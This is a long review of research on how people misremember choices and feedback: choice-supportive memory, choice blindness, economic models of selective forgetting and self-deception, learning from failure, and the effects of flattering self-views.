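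Better evidence comes from experiments that pick at random which item counts as chosen. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues led people to believe they had chosen between holiday destinations without seeing them, although the experimenters had fixed the outcome in advance. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer openly made the choice, ratings didn't change.

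Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe another solution that involves no deception. The experimenter picks two items at random, then pairs one with something the person dislikes and the other with something she likes a lot. She will almost certainly choose the first item and reject the second, so the choices are real but reveal little about how much she likes either item. This design also produced a positive spread, so choosing probably does change preferences, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

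### Do people have to remember the choice?

People may not need to remember a choice to change their preferences to justify it. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues tested this in 2001 with amnesic patients, who have great difficulty forming new memories of events. The patients ranked art prints, chose between some of them and ranked them again. Their rankings changed about as much as healthy people's, although the patients had little memory of choosing. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can reduce dissonance automatically, without remembering what caused it.

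But theirs was one of the studies open to Chen and Risen's objection. A spread that comes from imprecise ratings doesn't depend on memory, so amnesic patients should show it as much as anyone else.

In 2017, Mariam Chammat and colleagues repeated the comparison with a correction for this problem. Healthy people's preferences changed only for items they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting, and amnesic patients' preferences didn't change for items they had forgotten. This is the better study, but the experimenters couldn't control which choices people remembered. A choice that someone thought hard about may be easier to remember and also more likely to affect their preferences.

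If Chammat and colleagues are right, someone who forgets a bad choice doesn't need to rewrite it. Forgetting and rewriting would then be separate ways of dealing with an uncomfortable decision, and a person who was good at forgetting would do little rewriting.

### Remembering the chosen option as better

People also misremember facts about the options. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to make imaginary choices between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates. One roommate was considerate when others were studying but often passed out drunk at parties. The other would happily lend out a car but left dirty laundry around the room. Five to 45 minutes later, the students saw a list of these features mixed with new ones and had to say which person each feature belonged to, or that it was new.

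Mather and colleagues scored each student's memory by adding up the shares of features the student assigned in favour of one option (good features to that option and bad ones to the other) and subtracting the shares that favoured the other option. They then compared this score with the average for everyone who had seen the same options. The table shows how far memory leaned toward the student's own choice, in standard deviations, where zero would mean that the choice made no difference.

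| Decision | All features | Good features | Bad features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | .22 | .26 | .07 |
| Blind dates | .22 | .38 | −.19 |
| Roommates, first group | .35 | .45 | .12 |
| Roommates, second group | .44 | .48 | .20 |
| Roommates, rejecting one | .28 | .30 | .13 |

These effects are larger than they look because each score is measured from the average of everyone, including those who chose the other option. In the second roommate group, students who chose the English roommate differed from those who chose the Californian by nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

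This tendency is called choice-supportive memory. It mostly concerns good features, which the students also remembered less well. In the second roommate group, they mistook 54% of the new good features for old ones, but only 15% of the new bad ones. Mather and colleagues suggest that when people aren't sure which option had a feature, they reason that they presumably chose the better option, so a good feature probably belonged to it. The errors appeared even though the choices were imaginary and gave nobody much to regret.

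A version of Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. The students who chose the Californian may have paid more attention to the car, and might have remembered the Californian fondly even if they had chosen someone else. In some scenarios, students also assigned the new good features to the person they had chosen. They can't have noticed those features earlier, but they may have assigned them to the person they had liked from the start.

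*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people were given an option instead of choosing one. Their memories did not favour it. This may have been because they did not choose the option, or because it was assigned at random and they had no particular liking for it beforehand.

Two other findings are harder to explain by prior liking. In one experiment that Lind and colleagues describe, some people were told that the experimenters had assigned them an option in their best interest, and their memories favoured it about as much as if they had chosen it. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely reminded some people that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and their memories favoured the option they now believed they had chosen. The false reminder came after people had read about the options, so it can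 only have affected how they remembered them.

Both findings favour inference over self-protection as the explanation. Believing that an option was the better one is enough to make people remember it more favourably, even if someone else picked it. People may also want to think well of the option they ended up with, but that motive should also apply to an option they got at random.

Some evidence points to a motive. Lind and colleagues report that young adults showed more choice-supportive memory after thinking about how they had felt about the options, although they remembered the features equally well. But thinking about their feelings also reminds people which option they preferred. In the same study, older people who did better on tests of mental control showed less of the bias, which fits the idea that people guess and some check their guesses more carefully.

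There is much weaker evidence that people forget inconvenient facts about their options than that they attribute those facts to the wrong option. Lind and colleagues found misattribution in every study that looked for it, and all of those studies used recognition tests. Few studies have tested selective forgetting, and the main one, which used free recall, found no sign of it. Mather and colleagues found that in some scenarios students recognised more of the good features of the option they chose, but their choice never affected how many bad features they recognised. Someone who regrets buying a house with a leaking roof is therefore more likely to misremember it as having the other house's view than to forget the leak.

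### Defending a choice one didn't make

Some people don't notice when an experimenter swaps their choice for the alternative, an effect called choice blindness. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people tasted two jams and picked their favourite. The experimenters secretly switched the jams, gave people another taste of the jam they had supposedly chosen, and asked why they preferred it. Many explained why they preferred the jam they had just rejected. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues ran the experiment in a supermarket and reported in 2010 that shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

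Some shoppers may have noticed the switch and been too polite to say so. But in similar experiments with photographs of faces, people who were given the face they had rejected were later more likely to choose it over the one they had originally preferred. Politeness doesn't easily explain that. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't either, because these people's original preferences should have led them to choose the other face.

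Choice blindness is weak evidence for self-protection, because people who defend a jam they didn't choose have no mistake to hide. They seem to assume they had good reasons for choosing what is in front of them, and then look for some. Someone who has made a bad choice may do the same, and her memory will then look self-serving even if she feels no need to defend herself.

### Feedback on a decision

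All these experiments let people believe they chose well. Two recent studies from one research group in Milan tested what happens when people are told they chose badly. Participants imagined their first day in a new job and made ten decisions, each between two options. Whatever they chose, they were praised for five decisions and criticized for the other five, for example for wasting a lot of time. They then tried to recall which options they had picked.

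*Which type of feedback—Positive or negative- reinforces decision recall?* (Balconi, Angioletti and Allegretta, 2025), a pilot study with 20 people, found no difference in how accurately people recalled decisions after praise and after criticism, perhaps because the task was too easy. People took about 18% longer to recall a decision correctly after praise than after criticism.

In *Does receiving positive or negative feedback change our memories about a decision*, Allegretta, Ciminaghi and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 75 students and 42 managers. Overall, people recalled decisions slightly better after praise, but feedback explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The difference was clear only among the managers, who were about 20 years older on average. Allegretta and colleagues attribute this mainly to professional experience and suggest that people process criticism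 superficially, as in mnemic neglect.

The same five decisions always brought praise, so they may simply have been easier to remember. The students made the same decisions and showed no clear difference, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Guessing is a more serious problem. A manager who can't remember which option she picked may guess that it was the one that now seems better. That guess will tend to be right if she was praised for her choice and wrong if she was told she should have decided differently. With only two options, every error after criticism also replaces the criticised choice with the other one, so sensible guessing and self-protection produce the same mistakes. Letting people answer "I don't recall", as Zimmermann did, would have helped to tell the two apart.

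## Why would an agent hide facts from itself, and what does it end up believing?

An agent, meaning anyone or anything that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants, usually does better with accurate beliefs. But it may gain from hiding a fact from itself if not knowing would keep it working or make it feel better. Its beliefs then depend largely on whether it knows its memory is selective. An agent that knows this will be right on average, while one that doesn't will become overconfident, and more experience won't correct it.

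### How can anyone deceive themselves?

The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that someone who lies to herself would have to know the truth, as the liar, and also not know it, as the victim. In 1979 the psychologists Gur and Sackeim defined self-deception as holding two contradictory beliefs and having a motive for being unaware of one of them. Their definition doesn't explain what keeps that belief out of awareness.

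Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, explain how a person can hide a fact from herself by having her know it at one time and not at another. Suppose the researcher in the opening example reads the complaint about her statistics in March and decides in June whether to work on her next paper. In March she can affect how easily she will later recall the complaint by dwelling on the compliment, putting the editor's letter in a drawer, or looking for reasons to think the editor is a poor judge. By June she may no longer remember the complaint. Bénabou and Tirole treat this as a game between an earlier and a later self, who are the same person with different information.

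The researcher can hide facts from herself without erasing any memories. She only needs to make some easier to recall than others, for instance by going over only the good ones. In June she may even remember putting the letter away. But she could have done that because her desk was untidy, so she can't infer from it what the letter said.

### Two reasons to forget

The first reason an agent would hide facts from itself is to keep working. Many people are present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. Bénabou and Tirole represent this by multiplying later rewards by a number β when the effort is due now, where a β of 1 means no present bias.

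Suppose a successful paper is worth 100 points to the researcher. Her chance of success is 80% if her statistics are sound and 40% if the complaint is right. In March, when the effort and the reward both lie ahead, she thinks a 40% chance justifies up to 40 points of effort. In June the effort is immediate. If her β is 0.7, she will work only if the effort is less than 0.7 × 40 = 28 points. If it is between 28 and 40 points, she will give up in June on work she considered worthwhile in March.

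Moderate overconfidence could correct this, but too much could leave her worse off. If she believed in June that her chance was 57%, she would work whenever the effort required was 40 or less, exactly as she wanted in March. If she forgot the complaint and believed her chance was 80%, she would also work when the effort required was between 40 and 56, which would be a waste.

The second reason is that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. This reason applies even to someone with no present bias and no work to do. Bénabou and Tirole also mention a third reason, that people who believe in their own ability can more easily convince others of it.

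The first two reasons lead to different predictions when ability can replace effort. A student who needs only a pass may stop studying if she remembers her earlier good grades. She should therefore play down her successes if she wants to keep herself working, as defensive pessimists do, but remember them if she only wants to feel good about herself.

### What a person believes if she knows she forgets

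Bénabou and Tirole write λ for the probability that the later self recalls bad news. Amelio and Zimmermann at one point describe λ as the probability of forgetting, but here it always means recall. In the basic model, people receive either bad news or no news. They can forget bad news but can't invent it, so a later self who remembers bad news can trust the memory. A later self who remembers no news has to consider whether it received none or forgot bad news.

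If q is the probability that there was no bad news, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a blank memory is accurate:

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

Suppose bad news arrives 30% of the time and people recall it half the time. Then the probability that someone who recalls no bad news received none is r = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82. The table shows what 100 such people would believe. An aware person knows how often she forgets bad news, while a naive one assumes she received none whenever she remembers none.

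| What happened | People | Chance of no bad news, if aware | Chance of no bad news, if naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad news | 70 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Bad news, since forgotten | 15 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Bad news, still remembered | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average belief | | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Aware people are right on average, because 70 of them received no bad news, but 85 are individually wrong. The 15 who forgot bad news are far too optimistic, and the 70 who received none are a little too pessimistic, because they can't rule out having forgotten some.

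Most people can still be overconfident. Suppose that 60% of people receive bad news and recall it only one time in ten. Then out of 100 people, 54 have forgotten bad news, six remember it, and 40 had none. The 94 who remember no bad news each estimate a 40/94, or 43%, chance that they had none, while the true share is 40%. So 94% of people think they are slightly better than average. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in which 94% of college professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. The numbers above are invented to match that survey, but the example shows that such a result doesn't prove people are reasoning badly.

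The wish for a good self-image is a weaker motive for forgetting than it first seems, because forgetting can't change the average belief of a person who knows she does it. If her pleasure rises in proportion to her opinion of herself, what she gains by forgetting bad news equals what she loses by doubting herself after good news. Forgetting helps only if a low opinion hurts more than an equally high one pleases. If the reverse is true, she should seek out news about herself, including bad news. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that psychology gives little guidance on which is right.

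### Getting stuck in denial

How much a person should forget depends on how she will later interpret a gap in her memory, and that interpretation depends on how much she forgets. The same person can therefore have more than one stable habit of forgetting.

The researcher in the earlier example now has a 30% chance of receiving a complaint that lowers her chance of success from 80% to 40%. Her β is still 0.7, and the effort a paper takes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points.

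If she is honest with herself, she can trust a blank memory in June and will work if the cost is no more than 56. Forgetting a complaint would then help her when the cost is between 28 and 40 but hurt her when it is between 40 and 56. The harm outweighs the benefit, so she has good reason to remember complaints and can trust a blank memory.

If she habitually forgets complaints, she learns nothing from not remembering one. She puts her chance at 68%, the average of the two cases, and works at any cost up to about 48. Forgetting a complaint still helps when the cost is between 28 and 40, but now it hurts only when the cost is between 40 and 48. The gain is greater than the harm, so she has good reason to keep forgetting.

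Honesty is much better for her in this example. Forgetting gains her an average of about 0.13 points per paper by keeping her going after complaints, but it loses her about 1.66 because she gives up on papers that were worth the effort when there was no complaint. She would do better with a habit of honesty, but as long as she expects herself to forget every complaint, she still benefits from forgetting each one.

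Denial can be better than remembering everything when few tasks take enough effort to put off someone with a blank memory, because her self-doubt then seldom changes what she does. A third possible habit is to forget only some complaints. Bénabou and Tirole show that if forgetting takes no effort, this is never better than remembering everything. She forgets only some complaints when forgetting and remembering are equally good for her, so she gains nothing by forgetting and still has the self-doubt.

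Someone in denial can escape it by making forgetting harder. She could ask a friend to remind her of complaints, or write them down at once, as Darwin did with unwelcome facts. She can decide to do either before she hears the next complaint, when she is not yet tempted to forget it.

### What a person believes if she doesn't know

Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who are partly aware of their forgetting. In the example of 100 people, someone who allows for only half of what she forgets would put the probability that a blank memory means no bad news at 0.90 (0.70 / 0.775), and the average belief would be 0.77. They argue that complete naivety is implausible, because people who regularly forget bad news will probably notice.

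In *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (2024), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack instead assume that the agent takes the experiences it remembers to be the only ones it had. Each kind of experience has a fixed chance of being recalled, which the agent doesn't choose. The model therefore applies whether people forget failures to protect themselves or just rehearse their successes more often.

Suppose someone succeeds at half of her attempts, and later recalls 90% of her successes and 60% of her failures. After 1,000 attempts, she remembers about 450 successes and 300 failures, and concludes that she succeeds 450/750, or 60%, of the time. In general, if p is the true success rate and a and b are the chances of recalling a success and a failure, her belief settles at

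pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If she recalled 30% of successes and 20% of failures, she would still end up at 60%. If she recalled only 20% of each, she would eventually reach the true rate, so a poor memory causes lasting error only if it is selective.

More experience makes her more certain of the wrong number. By the usual statistical calculation, her 750 memories would put her success rate between about 56% and 64%, which excludes the true rate. After 10,000 attempts, the range would be 59% to 61%.

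The error doesn't always affect what she does. Suppose each success earns 100 points and each attempt deducts a fixed number. If the deduction is below 50, she rightly keeps trying, and if it is above 60, she rightly stops. But if it is 55, she expects to gain an average of 5 points per attempt and instead loses an average of 5. No amount of experience will make her stop, because her belief has settled at 60%. Fudenberg and colleagues call such an outcome a selective-memory equilibrium, in which the agent does what is best according to the record it remembers. They prove that if the agent's behaviour settles, it settles into such an equilibrium.

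### Blaming a colleague

Someone who overrates herself has to explain why things go worse than she expects. Suppose the researcher and a colleague each succeed half the time when working alone, and their joint projects succeed at the average of their two rates, which is also half. If she thinks her own rate is 60% but remembers the joint results without bias, she must conclude that her colleague succeeds 40% of the time.

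If she responds by doing 80% of the work herself, her opinion of the colleague gets much worse, even though neither person's ability has changed. She now expects her own share to contribute 0.8 × 60 = 48 percentage points of success. The projects still succeed 50% of the time, which leaves 2 points for the colleague's 20% share. She therefore infers that he succeeds only 10% of the time.

### Pairing criticism with praise

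Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people may remember criticism better if it comes with praise for something unrelated, because the praise makes the whole experience less unpleasant. In the example above, if the chance of recalling a failure rose from 60% to 80%, the person's estimate of her success rate would fall from 60% to 53%, close to the true 50%. Unrelated praise wouldn't change her estimate if her overconfidence were a fixed conviction, so this would be one way to tell whether it came from conviction or from forgetting.

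They cite an experiment in which people performed better after receiving criticism together with unrelated praise. Better performance doesn't show that people remembered the criticism, since the praise may have encouraged them. The prediction also relies on the main model's assumption that people remember an experience either completely or not at all. But the researcher in the opening example received criticism and praise in the same letter and remembered only the praise.

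### Is a little self-awareness better than none?

An agent that knows it forgets will still be misled if it thinks the forgetting is random. Someone who remembers 450 successes and 300 failures, and assumes she forgot both at the same rate, will still estimate her success rate at 60%. To correct the estimate, she has to know that she remembers 90% of her successes and 60% of her failures. She can then divide 450 by 0.9 and 300 by 0.6 to get 500 of each, which gives the correct rate of 50%.

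Partial awareness can even make an agent's decisions worse. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine someone who succeeds at 20% of quick jobs and remembers every success but only 3% of failures. After 1,000 jobs, she remembers 200 successes and 24 failures. Her best option is to do nothing, which earns nothing. She can also do a quick job, which earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, or a careful job, which is more likely to succeed but costs an extra 0.6.

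If she is naive, she thinks she succeeds 89% of the time, does quick jobs and loses an average of 0.6 on each. Suppose instead that she knows she forgets failures but thinks she remembers 12% of them. She scales her 24 remembered failures up to 200 and concludes that she succeeds half the time. A careful job then looks worth the extra cost, so she does careful jobs and loses an average of 0.8 on each.

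The example works only if she has lost count of her jobs. If she knew there had been 1,000 and that she never forgets a success, she could work out that the other 776 were failures. In their general treatment of partial awareness, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the agent keeps count, which doesn't fit their example. A tally of attempts may therefore help her more than a rough idea of how forgetful she is.

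### Inventing good news

People also remember successes that never happened. *Motivated False Memory* (Chew, Huang and Zhao, 2020) adds these false memories to Bénabou and Tirole's model by including good news as a third possibility. A person who has received no news can then invent good news, which removes the benefit of forgetting bad news. If people with no news always do this, only those who have forgotten bad news have a blank memory, so an aware person with a blank memory would conclude that she had received bad news.

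Bénabou and Tirole's model therefore predicts that present-biased people will forget more bad news, because they have more to gain from staying motivated, whereas Chew and colleagues' model predicts that these people will invent more good news but not necessarily forget more bad news.

The experiment described earlier, in which people judged old and new puzzles months after an intelligence test, fits the second prediction. In the 2018 version of the paper, which analyses 1,143 people in Singapore and Beijing, Chew and colleagues report that people who were more present-biased had more false memories of success but didn't forget more failures. This is only a correlation, and more than a third of the original participants never came back for the memory test.

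In the Singapore sample, 56% of people claimed to have solved one of the new puzzles and 63% claimed to have solved the other. Only about 5% said they had tried and failed. Chew and colleagues consider whether people were guessing from how well they usually did. But about 93% of people who claimed to remember a new puzzle said they had solved it, while success rates on the four old puzzles ranged from 59% to 87%. The researchers conclude that the memories were more flattering than people's actual results on the old puzzles.

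But those four puzzles seem to have been unusually hard. On the whole test, people averaged about 56 correct answers, and the highest score was 60. If 60 was full marks, people solved about 93% of the puzzles. They claimed to have solved the same share of the new puzzles they wrongly remembered seeing. Someone with such a false memory could have guessed from her overall record that she had solved the puzzle, with no wish to flatter herself. The correlation with present bias is harder to explain this way.

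Inventing successes increases a naive person's error. Suppose the person who recalls 450 successes and 300 failures also turns 50 of her forgotten failures into remembered successes. She now remembers 500 successes and 300 failures, so her estimated success rate rises from 60% to 62.5%.

### When honesty works, and when accidents spoil it

Hagenbach and Koessler (2022), in *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, drop present bias. In their model, the agent's earlier and later selves want the same things, including the pleasure of holding certain beliefs. The earlier self can record any news, good or bad, and the later self understands why some news might be missing.

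If recording never fails by accident, the person can end up remembering everything. Suppose a student's grade could be anything from A to F, and she will assume the worst if she finds no record. If she gets a D, she would rather record it than later believe she got an F. The same is true of every other grade above F, and she gains nothing by hiding an F.

This no longer holds if records sometimes go missing by accident. A blank could then mean that the student got a good grade and failed to record it, so she no longer has to assume the worst. If she gets an F, she can leave it out and later hope that she lost a better grade by accident. Hagenbach and Koessler show that people who care enough about their beliefs will always leave out some news on purpose when the news can take any value on a continuous scale.

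What agents forget depends on how harmful it would be to act on a false belief. If the harm would be small, they remember only good news. If it would be large, they may remember very good and very bad news and forget what lies between. A climber might forget that she is mediocre, but she has a strong reason to remember that a dangerous route is beyond her ability. An experiment that compared only very good and very bad feedback could therefore find no selective forgetting, even if people often forgot milder criticism.

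### Which assumptions does the evidence support?

Good evidence shows that people recall successes more accurately than failures, although the gap may be smaller than in the worked example. In Zimmermann's study, recall a month later was 91% accurate after good feedback and 50% accurate after bad. At those rates, someone who succeeds 50% of the time would believe they succeed 65% of the time. Prati and Saucet's closest replication found 89% and 75%, which would give a believed rate of 54%. Both calculations are rough, because the accuracy scores count lucky guesses as memories, and people who answered wrongly had often replaced the feedback with something else.

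Bad feedback kept its effect on Zimmermann's students when he warned them that they would need it, which suggests that people also have some control over what they recall, as Bénabou and Tirole assume. The result doesn't show that people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of forgetting as the model describes.

The evidence suggests that people are not fully aware of how selectively they forget. Zimmermann's students were about six times as likely to say they couldn't recall their feedback if it was bad. If good and bad feedback were equally common, a student who understood this pattern and couldn't recall her feedback should have put the odds that it was bad at about six to one. Forgetting would then have done little for her opinion of herself. Yet bad feedback lost most of its effect on students' opinions of themselves within a month, although this result came from different students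 than the memory test did.

In the study by Gödker and colleagues, investors who bet from memory also seem not to have corrected for what they had forgotten. But each study used a single unfamiliar task. People may learn to distrust their memory in areas where it has often been wrong, as Darwin did.

It is unclear whether people misremember more to keep themselves working or to feel good. The correlation between present bias and false memories favours the first motive. But when Chew and colleagues measured present bias from choices about money, the average β was 0.98, and someone with that β would want to overrate her chances by only about 2%. People may be more impatient about effort than about money, and some are much more impatient than average. Still, a motive that is so weak in most people is unlikely to explain such a widespread bias. The wish to feel good doesn't depend on present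 bias, so it may be the more common motive. A better test than the correlation would compare what people remember before a task they only need to pass with what they remember before one where every bit of ability counts.

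## Does forgetting one's faults prevent learning?

People can learn from a failure they have forgotten, because the lesson can outlast the memory of how they learned it. The researcher in the opening example could forget that the editor called her statistics careless and still check them more carefully from then on. She could also remember the complaint word for word and change nothing. In one common laboratory task, people seem to learn less from failure than from success, but hurt pride probably isn't the main reason.

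### Guessing what symbols mean

In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach report five studies with 1,674 people. In their best-known task, people see two symbols and guess which one means "animal" in a supposedly ancient script. The script is invented, so the researchers can tell some people that all their guesses were right and others that all were wrong. Later, people see the same two symbols and say which one stands for a non-living object. Because there are only two symbols, either feedback reveals the answer. People told they were right should pick the other symbol, and people told they were wrong should pick the same one again.

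People scored about 20 percentage points lower after failure. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's *You Think Failure is Hard?* describes another version, in which more than 300 telemarketers answered questions about customer service. Those who were told they were wrong did no better than chance when they were later tested.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. They report that people who had failed remembered fewer of their own answers a few minutes later than people who had received no feedback. People also reported lower self-esteem after failure than after success, and this difference statistically accounted for some of the gap in learning. When people watched someone else play, they learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes.

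### Consistent guesses

Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, shows that the task can produce this gap even if people learn equally well from success and failure. If someone thinks one symbol looks like a bird and learns nothing from the feedback, she may later pick the other symbol as the non-living object, which is consistent with her first answer. Her second answer is scored as right if she was told her first guess was right, and as wrong if she was told it was wrong.

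Let λ be the share of answers that people learn after either kind of feedback, and ρ the share of the remaining answers that are consistent. The gap between the scores after success and after failure is then

(2ρ − 1)(1 − λ)

If people learn half the answers and repeat their earlier answer on 70% of the rest, they score 85% after success (50 + 35) and 65% after failure (50 + 15).

Spiller gave the task to 395 people without feedback, and randomly labelled them "success" or "failure" only after they had finished. The "success" group scored 86% and the "failure" group 11%. In further experiments with real feedback, Spiller used symbols that led people to pick the same one both times. The effect reversed, so people seemed to learn less from success, and hurt pride can't explain either result.

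The people who received no feedback stuck to their guesses 88% of the time. If people in the original task did so equally often, and learned half the answers, the gap would be 38 points, nearly twice the real one. People who have just heard that they were wrong are probably less likely to stick to their guess, but a much weaker tendency to do so would be enough to explain the whole gap.

Consistency may also explain the supporting findings. Someone who watches another player hasn't made a guess of her own to be consistent with. Someone who has forgotten her guess can often work it out by looking at the symbols and choosing again. If she has heard that this choice was wrong, she may name the other symbol, and so seem to have a worse memory.

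*Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"* accepts that consistency explains the results of some versions of the task, but not the original. It argues that some forms of consistency require people to stick with their first intuition instead of updating it as they learn. This argument doesn't fully answer Spiller, whose model applies consistency only to the answers people didn't learn. In *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, Fishbach (2026) now says that consistency and the wish to avoid threatening information both operate in the task and are hard to separate.

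### Hurt pride or a harder inference?

Direct evidence that failure in this task hurts people's pride is weak. In *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, Gok and Fyfe (2022) asked 324 online workers how far the first round had undermined their self-esteem. Ratings on a five-point scale averaged 3.0 to 3.1 after success and 3.2 to 3.4 after failure, which isn't a significant difference. But people who had just heard that every answer was right had no reason to give such high ratings, so the question may not have measured threat to self-esteem properly.

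Gok and Fyfe also tried to make the feedback less personal by changing "You answered this question incorrect!" to "The answer was incorrect!", but this made no clear difference. In their first experiment, with 203 students, the average score was 94% after success and 72% after failure, and the gap was about as large with either wording.

Another explanation is that failure is harder to learn from. Someone who hears "incorrect" has to work out that the other symbol was right and then remember a symbol she didn't choose. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) tested this by showing some people the right answer. In a separate experiment, they kept the payments the same but told some people they would lose money for wrong answers and others they would gain money for right ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on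 the later test.

| | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Heard only "correct" or "incorrect" | 62 | 86 |
| Also saw the right answer | 75 | 85 |
| Gained money for right answers | 52 | 88 |
| Lost money for wrong answers | 70 | 79 |

Showing people the right answer reduced the gap between scores after success and scores after failure from 25 points to 10, as one would expect if they had struggled to work it out. But the evidence that the gap really shrank is borderline (p = .084). Changing how the experimenters described the payments had a clearer effect, though it made the right answer no easier to work out and failure no less painful. Perhaps people concentrated harder when they had something to lose. However, the gap narrowed partly because scores after success fell by nine points.

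Some people overlook the value of bad news even when they haven't failed at anything. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe a game with three boxes: one wins 80 cents, one wins 20 cents and one loses a cent. Before choosing a box, players can find out which one holds the 20 cents or which one holds the loss. Players who know where the loss is can avoid it and win an average of 50 cents. Players who know where the 20 cents is should pick one of the other two boxes, which wins an average of about 40 cents. Roughly a third of players asked about the 20 cents.

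The 2019 studies found the gap even when learning from failure took less mental effort than learning from success, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it either.

*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments that Gok and Fyfe ran with 1,306 people. The gap appeared again whether the feedback mentioned the person or only the answer, and whether people expected the task to be easy or hard. It disappeared when the answers followed a rule and people received a short lesson on the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed learned new material better than people who had succeeded. Because people who had failed could still learn from the lesson, failure probably hadn't made them tune out for long.

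Fishbach also notes that people who try to answer a question before seeing the answer learn more than people who see both together. A wrong guess can therefore help if the right answer follows. An editor who explains which test a researcher should have run will probably teach her more than one who only calls her work careless, however politely.

None of this shows that forgetting failures is harmless. In the symbol task, nobody could have known which guesses were wrong, so a wrong guess may threaten people less than a real fault would. The task also measures whether people learn the answers, not what they learn about themselves. Someone could learn from every mistake and still overestimate how often she gets things right the first time. She might then keep attempting things that aren't worth attempting, as in the earlier example of selective memory.

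### Do flattering illusions help?

Overestimating oneself may have benefits that make up for such losses. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) argued that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events, and are too optimistic about their future. The idea grew out of research in which, according to *Self Enhancement Self Affirmation* (2008), such beliefs had helped women adjust to breast cancer. Taylor and Brown proposed that these illusions make people happier, better able to care for others, and more hard-working. Someone who overrates her chances will try more often, and some of those attempts will succeed.

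Much of their evidence was correlational. They cited studies in which mildly depressed people and people with low self-esteem recalled good and bad information about themselves equally often, while others recalled more of the good. But low mood could cause balanced memory, or balanced memory could cause low mood. They also cited an experiment that led some people to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure, and led others to do the opposite. The first group was in a better mood afterwards. This is better evidence of cause, but only for a short-lived mood.

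Some of Taylor and Brown's evidence that people have illusions is also weaker than it looks. They called it logically impossible for most people to be better than average, but if nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, nine of the ten are better than average. Bénabou and Tirole showed that most people can also rationally believe they are slightly better than average.

C. Randall Colvin and Jack Block criticised Taylor and Brown's theory in 1994. Critics have argued that people who overrate themselves set goals they can't reach, see little need to improve, and put others off by boasting. Taylor and Brown replied the same year in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, arguing that people's belief in their own abilities helps them do productive work even if the belief is somewhat illusory.

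The best later evidence is *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 299 samples with 126,916 people. People with more flattering self-views reported being happier and less depressed, but the correlation was small (r = .18, or about 3% of the variation). It was much the same (.20) in studies that compared self-ratings with test scores or other people's ratings, so real ability doesn't seem to explain it.

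Replication Index, a blog that criticises psychological research, objects that most of these studies relied on people's own ratings of their well-being. Someone who exaggerates her intelligence may exaggerate her happiness too. Dufner and colleagues found a smaller correlation (.12) when other people judged how well adjusted someone was. This makes it less likely that exaggeration explains the whole result, although someone who talks herself up may also convince her friends that she is happy. Taylor et al. (2003) measured stress responses instead, and found lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in people with more flattering self-views.

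In ten studies that followed people over time, those with more flattering self-views tended to be slightly better adjusted later, even after allowing for how well adjusted they were at the start (β = .14). That fits Taylor and Brown's account, but other differences between people could also explain it.

Strangers tended to like people with flattering self-views, but those who knew them well did not. Others saw people who overrated their competence as more capable but less warm.

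The meta-analysis therefore supports a modest version of Taylor and Brown's claim about happiness. It doesn't show that forgetting one's faults causes the benefit, because a person can have a flattering self-view for other reasons. It also didn't measure learning. In research by Carol Diener and Carol Dweck, which Taylor and Brown cite, some children remembered their successes well and seemed not to recognise that they had failed, yet they responded to failure by looking for ways to overcome it. Flattering memories can apparently go together with learning, though these children may have differed from others in many ways.

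### Does selective memory keep people the same?

Greenwald argued that biased memory keeps a person's self-knowledge in order. But studies of amnesia suggest that people who lose the record of their past keep their sense of their own character, so they don't seem to depend on a selective record to know what they are like.

In 1996, Stanley Klein and colleagues described W.J., a student who had temporarily lost her memories of her first months at college after a head injury. While she had amnesia, her description of what she had been like at college closely matched the one she gave after her memory returned. Klein and colleagues later studied D.B., an older man who couldn't recall any events from his life. His ratings of his own personality agreed well with his daughter's ratings of him. He couldn't describe her personality nearly as well, so he wasn't just giving answers that would fit anyone.

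These patients seem to have stored a summary of their traits separately from the events it was based on. Such a summary can sometimes change even when the person remembers none of those events. Endel Tulving reported in 1993 that K.C., whose personality had changed after a motorcycle accident, described his new personality much as his mother did, although he remembered no events from his life. But K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Klein and colleagues studied, could no longer correct her view of herself, so she still described the person she had been before her illness rather than the person her family now saw.

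These are single cases, and the patients formed most of their self-knowledge while their memories still worked, so selective memory may have shaped it. The cases show only that people can have a steady view of themselves without keeping a flattering set of memories, or any memories of events.

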